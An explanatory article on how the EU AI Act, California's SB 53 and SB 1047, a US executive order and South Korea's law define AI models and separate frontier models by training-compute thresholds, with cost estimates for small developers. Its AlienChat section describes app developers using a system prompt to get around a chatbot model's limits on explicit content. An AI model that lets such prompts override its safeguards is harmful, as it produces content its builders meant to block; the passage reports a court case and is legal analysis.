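# Defining "AI model" in law: do rules for frontier systems also reach small, private or internal models?

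## What do laws mean by an AI model, and how does it differ from an AI system?

An AI model is the trained part of an artificial intelligence product. It is a mathematical object that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is the whole product that people use, including the model and other software such as a chat window, safety filters and search tools. For example, ChatGPT is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. Since 2023, governments have written rules for the developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models. The US federal government did so for a while by executive order. The European Union included such rules in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, and California followed in September 2025 with a statute, SB 53.

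All of these rules impose duties that depend on the word "model", so nobody can reliably predict whom they bind until the word is clearly defined. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a company that cannot tell whether its product falls in the regulated category may pay to comply with rules that never applied to it, or may break rules without knowing, and the public gets more litigation and less protection. The paper is about the word "frontier", but "model" raises the same problem and has had much less attention.

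### What a model consists of

Nearly all the models that these laws target are neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters (also called weights), which are numbers that a computer combines with the input through many steps of multiplication and addition to produce an output. The architecture is the plan that sets which numbers are combined with which, and in what order.

Training sets the parameters, which start out random. For a language model, a program feeds in text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. When training stops, the parameters usually stay fixed, and the developer has a file containing them. Anyone with that file, the architecture and a suitable computer can run the model.

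Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training a model takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Engineers commonly estimate it for a language model as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer can make this estimate before training begins, which is one reason lawmakers like to set thresholds in terms of compute.

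A developer can build on an existing model instead of starting from random numbers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, for instance to make a general language model answer like a tax adviser. Some methods, the best known being LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that adjusts their effect. In distillation, the developer generates many outputs with a strong model and trains another, often smaller, model to imitate them.

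A system prompt consists of standing instructions that an app's operator places before every conversation. It can greatly change the model's output, but it does not change the model's parameters.

### Small, private and internal models

"Small", "private" and "internal" describe different properties of a model, and a law can treat each of them differently. People who ask whether frontier rules reach such models tend to treat these as one question, roughly about everything that isn't a big public chatbot.

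A model can be called small because it has few parameters, because it took little compute to train, or because a small company made it. These senses do not always coincide, since a start-up can fine-tune a very large model and the largest companies train tiny ones for phones. "Private" is even vaguer. It can mean that the developer never released the model, that the developer supplies it to a single client, or that somebody runs it at home for personal use. An internal model is one that the developer uses only inside its own organisation.

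A model can be small, private or internal without being all three. A leading laboratory's best unreleased model is internal but very large. A model that a contractor builds for one bank is private in the everyday sense, but the contractor has handed it to someone else, which for a frontier model would count as deployment under SB 53. A hobbyist's fine-tuned model on a laptop may be small, private and internal. Size is relevant to compute thresholds, and handing a model over to terms such as "deploy" or "placing on the market". Internal use raises the separate question of whether a developer's own use can trigger a duty, as it can for AI systems under the EU term "putting into service".

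### How the word "model" changed its meaning

The fullest survey of how official texts use the two terms is *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, by Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026). They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, mainly from the EU, the United States, China and international bodies. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The ratio is rough, because the counts include some duplicates and the academic search covered only work in English. But it is plausible that definitions of systems outnumber definitions of models, since regulators spent years thinking about finished products, such as credit scorers and hiring tools, and had little reason to define the models inside them.

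Most official definitions derive from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, which took its scheme from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the textbook, a model is a program's internal representation of parts of the world it cannot observe, such as food going off in a closed fridge. The model makes predictions, and another part of the program uses those predictions to choose an action.

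The OECD's 2019 report kept that sense. It describes a model as an "actionable representation" of all or part of an AI system's surroundings, while a separate "operational logic" turns inputs into recommendations or decisions. In 2022 the OECD introduced "AI model" as a separate term. It kept the representation wording almost unchanged, but its diagram put the AI model where the operational logic had been. By 2024 the OECD's wording matched the diagram, with an explanatory memorandum describing an AI model as "a core component of an AI system" that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs.

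The change fits the technology. In an older delivery robot, the street map is the model, and the route planner that uses the map is separate. A language model has no such division, because the network that learned from the text also writes the answer. Sun and colleagues add evidence that usage has changed. Fine-tuning makes a language model a less accurate picture of its training data, since it then produces far less offensive text than the data contain, but nobody thinks this makes it less of a model. The OECD also had to cover systems that learn by trial and error which action to take, without building any picture of their surroundings, because those systems contained no model under the 2019 wording.

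The OECD added the new meaning without withdrawing the old one. Sun and colleagues find five different descriptions of an AI model in the 2024 memorandum, including a component, a representation and an input-output function, and the OECD concedes in it that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist". The drafters also said that their definition of an AI system deliberately leaves liability aside. This did little harm in a non-binding text, but the OECD's vocabulary then passed into international technical standards, into the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and into the AI Act, where legal duties depend on it. Sun and colleagues hold that the OECD compounded the confusion. That is a little harsh, because the OECD's experts were describing a field, and it was legislators who chose to use that description to allocate responsibility.

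### A definition with a testable boundary

Sun and colleagues propose two definitions of each term, one to explain the idea and one to apply. In the explanatory definitions, an AI model is a computational construct that infers outputs from inputs and forms the reasoning or knowledge core of an AI system. An AI system takes inputs from a physical or virtual environment and produces outputs that influence one. On this view, a model cannot be a system by itself because it has no contact with an environment.

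The second pair, which covers only present-day neural networks, is the useful one for a lawyer. A model is "trained parameters and their architecture", where architecture means the exact specification needed to run those parameters. A system is one or more models, plus an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, plus the configuration that ties everything together. To decide whether some element belongs to the model, one asks whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. (Architecture fails the second condition, and the authors let it in anyway because parameters cannot produce anything without it.)

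The test gives a clear answer for most components. The weights are part of the model, and so is a LoRA adapter, which comes from training and does nothing on its own. A mixture-of-experts network, which uses different sub-networks for different inputs, counts as one model because the sub-networks produce a single inference together. The model does not include the system prompt, the temperature setting (which controls how random the output is), or a database that the system searches for documents during a conversation.

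Safety filters are hard to classify. A filter made of hand-written rules is plainly outside the model, but one that is itself a small trained network meets both conditions. Sun and colleagues therefore answer "in some cases", though elsewhere in the paper they treat output filters as system components without qualification. Their rule about joint inference suggests that a trained filter working on its own is a second model in the same system, not part of the first.

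Developers also use the terms inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward. Anthropic made the same switch between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level filtering. Sun and colleagues think that anyone who provides something that clearly contains a model should have the duties of a model provider, regardless of how it is packaged or what else it includes. They do not claim to settle when a modified model becomes a new one.

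### Three laws and their base definitions

The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" (a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks), but not "AI model". The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Zooming in on AI*, derives a rough definition from Recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble: a model is an essential part of a system and becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The firm concludes that the Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, but does not regulate other models as models. A company that trains a narrow network to read X-rays therefore has duties under the Act only once the network goes into a system. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models do not clearly define "AI model" either, according to Sun and colleagues.

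Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, defined both terms. An AI model was a component of an information system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system was any software, hardware, tool or other utility that operates wholly or partly using AI. Of the three laws, this one most clearly distinguished the model, as a component, from the whole system. It is no longer in force. *Lineage Entries*, a set of expert commentaries on AI definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues from Aspen Digital, dates its revocation to 20 January 2025.

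California's SB 53 takes a third approach by defining "artificial intelligence model" in words that the OECD and the EU use for an AI system (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, archived in the policy database AGORA).

| | OECD 2024, "AI system" | EU AI Act, "AI system" | SB 53, "artificial intelligence model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | machine-based system | machine-based system | engineered or machine-based system |
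| Autonomy | varies between systems | varying levels | varies in level |
| Change after deployment | varies between systems | possible | not mentioned |
| Objectives | explicit or implicit | explicit or implicit | explicit or implicit |
| Activity | infers from input how to generate outputs | infers from input how to generate outputs | can infer from input how to generate outputs |
| Examples of outputs | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | none |
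| Effect | can influence physical or virtual environments | can influence physical or virtual environments | outputs can influence physical or virtual environments |

Taken literally, this definition makes an entire chatbot product, including its filters, an "artificial intelligence model" in California. Other parts of the statute suggest a narrower meaning. A "model weight" is a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts, and frontier models are identified by the compute used to train them. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", a phrase with little point if the model already included that software. Miranda Bogen, who wrote the entry on SB 53 for Lenhart and colleagues' collection, reads the statute's model definitions as possibly leaving out scaffolding (the code that lets a model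 use tools and work in steps), the routers that choose which model handles a request, and safety filters. This narrower reading is probably right, since training compute is a property of trained parameters and a chat window has no trained parameters. The drafting is still odd, because readers have to infer the meaning of "model" from the provisions that use it.

### Why a spam filter is an AI model

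All of these base definitions are very broad. An ordinary spam filter, for example, meets every element of SB 53's definition. It is a machine-based system with some autonomy, because nobody approves each decision. Its objective is to keep junk out of an inbox. It infers an output, the label "spam", from the text of an incoming message, and the label influences a virtual environment by moving the message to another folder. The filter also uses statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, as the executive order required. If it is a small neural network, it has trained parameters and an architecture, so it also meets the definition of Sun and colleagues, which is precise about where a model ends but sets no minimum size or importance.

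Legislators narrow the term "AI model" by adding qualifiers. SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A spam filter meets none of these conditions. SB 53 then adds a compute threshold to define a "frontier model". The EU requires a general-purpose model to show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. The executive order's main category, the "dual-use foundation model", had the most conditions. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be usable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

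The base definitions therefore do almost nothing to settle whether a law covers small, private or internal models. None mentions the developer's size, the amount of compute, or whether anyone outside the company has used the model. A hobbyist's model and a laboratory's secret one are both AI models under these definitions, so if a duty does not apply to them, it is because of a qualifier or exemption.

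The qualifiers are also vague. Bogen expects disputes over "broad data set" and "generality of output", which SB 53 leaves undefined. Stan Adams, writing on the EU guidelines in the same Aspen Digital collection, notes that the Commission never explained what it takes to perform a task "competently". A more substantive problem is that tests of generality exclude any narrow model, even a dangerous one. The executive order partly addressed this with a separate, lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Bogen observes that SB 53's definition does not account for narrower models that pose foreseeable harm.

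### AlienChat: who made the output?

A criminal case in Shanghai shows how important the distinction between a model and the system around it can be. AlienChat was a companion chatbot that two developers launched in 2023. They connected their app to foreign language models rather than training their own, and wrote a system prompt. According to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), the prompt included a line telling the model to expect explicit sexual content. Police detained the developers in April 2024, when the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying. In a random sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users, the court classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years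 in prison and the other to eighteen months.

The dispute was about why the underlying model kept writing pornography in this app, since nobody denied that it could. According to Sun and colleagues, the defence argued that the ability was inherent in a model somebody else had built, and that the app merely exposed it. The court looked at the developers' own changes to the system prompt, handling of safety constraints and design of the interaction. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, all of these lie outside the model because none of them alters a trained parameter. The definitions therefore point to the people who built the system, as the court did.

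The definitions did not decide the case, and Sun and colleagues do not claim they did. The offence depends on who makes obscene material, not on what counts as an "AI model". A clear boundary between model and system does help sort the evidence, by separating harm caused by deployment choices from harm latent in the model. Here the evidence was mixed. A defence lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, told the South China Morning Post that the foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic replies anyway, and that technical experts had testified to this. If so, the prompt may have amplified a tendency already in the parameters, and a rule for classifying components cannot settle how to divide blame between the prompt and the model. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected on different grounds, arguing that the developers had supplied a tool and at most helped users, who were not charged.

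Chinese authorities struggled with the question throughout the case. Liu Siwei (刘思维, 2026) reports in the Beijing News article *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* that the charge changed at each stage. The police referred the case for making obscene material and illegally using an information network. The prosecutors who brought it to trial charged dissemination instead. The trial court convicted the developers of making obscene material, largely because they had used system prompts to bypass the model's moral limits. In its final ruling on 3 December 2026, the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to making and disseminating obscene material and left the sentences unchanged.

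The trial court also described the developers' prompt-writing as training the app into a tool for obscene output. A judge in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, used the same verb about another group of app developers, as Legal Daily (法治日报) reported in *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). That court held them responsible because they controlled what the app could produce, even though users chose the characters and typed the requests. The loose use of "training" doesn't matter in a pornography trial, where responsibility depends on control over the output. But in a statute that puts duties on whoever trains a model, it would make every app builder who writes a system prompt a model developer.

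## How do laws separate frontier models from all the others?

Lawmakers narrow the term "AI model" with tests of generality, training compute, developer size and release. Generality and compute determine which models the laws cover. Developer size, which California measures by revenue, mostly affects how heavy the duties are, and release mostly affects when they begin. Compute is the most important of these tests, and the main thresholds today are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

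### Generality in California and the EU

SB 53 uses training compute to separate frontier models from other foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, whether on whole numbers or on floating-point ones. The definition doesn't test ability, so it covers a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but not a brilliant one trained with 5 × 10^25. A person becomes a "frontier developer" on starting a training run that is meant to exceed the threshold, so the status can apply before a frontier model exists.

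The AI Act does not use the term "frontier model". Its base category is the general-purpose AI model. Under Article 3(63) (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page), such a model must be general and competent at many tasks, and other companies must be able to build it into a variety of products. The article also mentions training on large amounts of data by self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data from other parts without human labels. The words "including where" introduce this phrase, so it describes a typical case rather than a condition. The definition applies however the company supplies the model, but it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

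SB 53 defines generality mainly by the developer's choices of data and design, while the AI Act defines it by what the model can do. The two tests give the same result for a large chatbot model, but they could differ on a model that a company trained for one job and that turned out to be good at many. That model would be general-purpose in the EU, but in California its developer could argue that nobody had designed it for generality. The EU test is probably closer to what lawmakers care about, but it is much harder to apply in advance, which is why the Commission added a compute figure.

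### The EU's two tiers

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties. In its published answers on the subject, the European Commission lists technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these. Providers of systemic-risk models, the upper tier, must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against theft and attack.

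A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard changes as the most advanced models improve, and it can't be checked by calculation, so Article 51 adds a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

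The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An annex to the Act lists factors for the Commission to consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, results on benchmarks (standard tests) and the number of users. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* therefore calls the EU threshold sufficient but not necessary for the upper tier, though "sufficient" is a little too strong because a provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption. California's SB 53 allows neither designation nor rebuttal, so compute alone decides whether a foundation model is a frontier model.

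### Where the numbers came from

The oldest threshold still in use is 10^26 operations, from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order's main definition was based on dangerous abilities, which a company cannot easily report before measuring them. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for the reporting duty, and set interim conditions itself. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that these covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. No model on the market had reached 10^26 at the time, so the general threshold applied only to the next generation of models. The order is no longer in force, but state law still uses the 10^26 threshold.

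The EU's AI Act of June 2024 set a threshold ten times lower than the American one. Crossing the American threshold triggered a reporting duty that developers could not contest, while crossing the European one creates a presumption that either side can depart from.

California adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its drafts show how a single "or" or "and" can change which models a law covers. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations or if developers could expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. As training methods improved, the second test would have brought in models that were cheaper to train. The final version covered a model above 10^26 only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. This would have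 changed nothing at first, because any training run of that size then cost more than $100 million. As computing got cheaper, though, it would have exempted more and more models.

SB 53 dropped both additions and kept only the compute threshold of 10^26. An earlier draft also covered foundation models below that threshold. Excluding them was one of several changes legislators made in response to the bill's opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York and Illinois use the same threshold in their frontier laws.

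South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also uses a 10^26 threshold but adds two other criteria. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the frontier duties apply to AI that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, applies cutting-edge technology, and is likely to have broad and significant effects on fundamental rights. Andrew Eichen points out in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a model must meet all three. This makes the Korean category the narrowest of those in force, because a 10^26 model can presumably leave the category once it is no longer state of the art. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period of at least a year in which the ministry will generally defer fines.

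Eichen gives the Korean figure as operations "per second", which is a common mistake. The laws set their thresholds by the total number of operations used in training, however long it takes. Operations per second measure a computer's speed, and no existing machine comes close to 10^26 per second.

The lowest figure, 10^23, is the newest, and it appears in guidelines, not in the AI Act. The Commission proposed 10^22 in its consultation paper in 2025, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records, and raised it tenfold in the final text of 18 July 2025. Neither EU figure has changed since. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the 10^25 presumption as it was. A few days later Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the current indicative threshold. (The firm dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's own text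 bears the 2025 date.)

### Working out a model's compute

The computation used to train a language model, C, is usually estimated as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

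Take four models that generate text and that their developers trained on broad data:

- 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22
- 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25
- 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

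| Model | Compute | EU AI Act | California, New York, Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion × 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | below the indicative line for general-purpose models | not a frontier model | below the threshold |
| 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | general-purpose, lower tier | not a frontier model | below the threshold |
| 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | general-purpose, presumed systemic risk | not a frontier model | below the threshold |
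| 1 trillion × 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | general-purpose, presumed systemic risk | frontier model | meets the compute test, other criteria still apply |

Executive Order 14110 would have sorted them as the state laws do, with only the largest above the line.

The 8-billion-parameter model is barely bigger than the 7-billion one, but its developer trained it on seven and a half times as much text, which puts it over the EU's lower threshold. So a model with few parameters, which might run on a laptop, can still be a general-purpose AI model. The consultation paper's threshold of 10^22 would have covered the 7-billion model too. The provider of the 405-billion model must notify the Commission and manage systemic risks in the EU, but the model used less than two fifths of the compute that would make it a frontier model in California.

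Before rounding, the trillion-parameter model's total is 1.02 × 10^26, just 2% over the threshold. A developer who stopped at 16 trillion tokens would finish under it, at 9.6 × 10^25. Estimates are rarely accurate to within 2%. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, while SB 53 sets no margin of error.

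The Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, and this limit matters more every year. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so the relevant P is that smaller number. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, the estimate would be 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 5.1 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's upper line. A model's total parameter count is therefore not enough to determine which tier it is in.

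A developer can instead calculate training compute from the hardware. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of its examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second. At 50% utilisation, this comes to about 10^23 operations. For a newer language model, the Commission assumes chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At the same utilisation, these chips would take about 56,000 chip-hours to reach 10^23 operations. That is 64 chips running for five weeks, which a modest company can rent. Reaching 10^26 operations would be a major industrial project, taking 56 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for nearly four months.

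Laws differ in which compute they count toward the total. For the 10^23 test, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 test, it counts in principle all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including compute used to generate synthetic (machine-made) training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count safety evaluations or exploratory experiments that only inform the researchers. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data.

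These additions can move a model into the EU's upper tier. A model that comes to 9 × 10^24 by the simple formula falls just short, but another 12% of compute used for reinforcement learning and private synthetic data would put it over the threshold. A model can also cross the threshold after release, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's life. Providers below the threshold therefore have to keep counting compute.

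### Why 10^23 is only indicative

Article 3(63) gives developers little they can check, so the Commission needed a number. It considered a list of tasks unworkable because these models vary so much. As a starting point, its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it meets both of two conditions: its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason to a degree that no other type of output allows. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the consultation paper did not include this output test.

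The 10^23 threshold derives from a recital in the Act's preamble, which says that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. To convert this into compute, the Commission estimated the totals for eight widely used models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, so one of the eight falls below the threshold they are supposed to justify. The threshold is also harder to reach than the recital might suggest, since a model with a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens of training data to reach it. At the original 10^22, it would have needed 1.7 trillion.

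The Commission explains in a footnote why it raised the figure. Several examples in the consultation paper were below 10^23, but academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and the Commission decided they did not represent the models the Act is meant to cover. Many models still exceed the higher threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it, and another 126 that might be.

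Some models pass the indicative test and still fall outside the legal definition, because they do only one thing well. The Commission gives several examples, each trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold:

- a model that transcribes speech
- a model that reads text aloud
- a model that sharpens images, and another that fills in their damaged parts
- a model that composes songs from written prompts and lyrics
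- a model that makes sound effects and can produce speech, but only of poor quality

Chess and weather models with the same compute fail even the indicative test, since they do not generate language, images or video. The Commission applies its own wording somewhat loosely in the image examples. The test refers to making images from *text*, which a tool for sharpening photographs does not do, but the Commission treats that tool as passing the test and then excludes it for being narrow. The tool would be excluded either way.

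Conversely, a model below the 10^23 threshold is general-purpose if it "exceptionally" shows significant generality and handles a wide range of tasks competently. The 7-billion-parameter model above could be such a case, so its provider cannot rely on the 8.4 × 10^22 figure alone. As training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold will be able to do more, so these exceptions should become more common.

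The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of Article 3(63). But the Commission enforces these rules, has had the power to fine since 2 August 2026, and has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines. Most companies will therefore probably treat 10^23 as the threshold, and disputes will probably concern narrow models above it and unusually capable ones below it.

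### Rebutting the presumption at 10^25

The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, so it has more legal force, but a provider can contest the classification that results from it. The provider should estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate.

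The provider may argue with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider must support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is not finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the data and the expected use of tools. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 has an easier case to make than one at 9 × 10^25.

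A provider cannot avoid the upper tier by promising filters or other safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. This makes sense because, if good safeguards took a model out of the tier, the systemic-risk rules would no longer require the provider to maintain them.

The duties still apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model counts as a systemic-risk model from the moment it met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later on other grounds.

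The standard for rebuttal also changes over time. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so the Commission expects the bar to change as models improve. The 10^25 compute threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it. A model just above the threshold was close to the frontier when the Act was passed, but a new model trained with that much compute may now be far behind. Its provider still has to notify the Commission, but would have a better case for leaving the upper tier than in 2024.

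## Would a start-up, a university or a hobbyist be covered?

A small developer can reach the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations with about $140,000 of rented computing. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 costs about a thousand times as much, so few start-ups and no hobbyists will reach it. For developers that reach it, the American states add a revenue test, which determines how heavy their duties are. The EU has no revenue test and covers small providers, but it lightens some of their duties.

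### What it costs to reach each threshold

Reaching 10^23 operations costs about $139,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The modern chip in the Commission's example has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. A developer who achieves 40% of that gets about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour, and so needs about 69,400 chip-hours to reach 10^23.

| Training compute | Threshold for | Chip-hours | Cost at $1 per hour | Cost at $2 per hour | Cost at $4 per hour |
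|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU general-purpose model (indicative) | 69,000 | $69,000 | $139,000 | $278,000 |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 6.9 million | $6.9 million | $13.9 million | $27.8 million |
| 10^26 | frontier model in US state laws | 69 million | $69 million | $139 million | $278 million |

At 50% utilisation, every figure would be about a fifth lower. The table leaves out salaries, data, failed runs and preliminary experiments, which together can cost more than the final run.

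A start-up with its first round of funding can afford 10^23 operations, and so can a university group with a good grant. A hobbyist would need to be rich, because the job would take eight years on a single rented chip, so they would have to rent dozens. Reaching 10^25 takes a well-funded start-up or a national research programme. Only the largest technology companies, governments, and a small number of laboratories that have raised very large sums from investors can reach 10^26. Universities often use public supercomputers without paying rent, but a university with 1,000 chips of the same kind would still need almost eight years to reach 10^26.

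These prices will fall while the thresholds stay the same. If the price of an operation halved every two years, 10^26 operations would cost about $35 million by 2030, and many more start-ups could afford them.

### SB 1047 and the start-ups

Debate over SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier law, came to focus largely on small developers, and the early drafts gave them some reason to worry. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The March version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform similarly on common benchmarks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

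The April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) compared a model's performance with that of models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. If the compute needed for a given performance halved every year, a developer could match the 2024 standard in 2027 with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $17 million. The bill would therefore have reached smaller developers over time without being amended.

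MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports concern that the clause would cover smaller models of similar general ability even if they did worse on every benchmark. The AI Alliance, an association of technology developers and users, complained that the benchmarks were undefined. The complaint was fair, because the text referred only to benchmarks commonly used for the best foundation models. A start-up would have had to predict its model's results on unnamed tests before training it.

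Wiener's amendments of 5 June removed the similar-performance clause and added the cost floor of $100 million. The blogger TheZvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this "the Big Flip" and thought it severely weakened the bill. The legal blog Inside Global Tech describes the floor as designed to exclude small companies' models. In August, Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still quoted the AI Alliance's objection to a clause that Wiener had removed in June.

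Developers had to calculate the cost at average market prices for cloud computing, so a company that owned its chips couldn't get below the $100 million threshold by counting only its electricity bill, and a university couldn't do so by using donated machine time. At the efficiency assumed above, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million once chips rented for less than $1.44 an hour.

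Start-ups kept objecting after June. A coalition letter published by the think tank R Street predicted that the new definition would cause confusion and that compliance costwould discourage people from starting companies in California. Opponents also called the thresholds arbitrary and liable to shift. They were right that the compute threshold could shift, since the final *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have let a state agency change it from 2027. But the agency could not have changed the cost floor, which would have risen only with inflation. A model that cost $20 million to train would therefore not have been covered, even if the agency had set a much lower compute threshold.

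Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and about 140 AI start-ups warned in a letter that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. They were worried about a provision that required developers to certify certain safety judgments under penalty of perjury. The bill's supporters replied, more convincingly, that perjury requires an intentional lie, not just a wrong prediction. The April text also protected developers who made a good-faith error about whether a model qualified for an exemption, provided they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied.

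The California Chamber of Commerce had a stronger complaint about the same exemption, which was that developers had to decide whether a model was safe enough to qualify before training it, when they had nothing to test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the exemption confusing and removed it in June.

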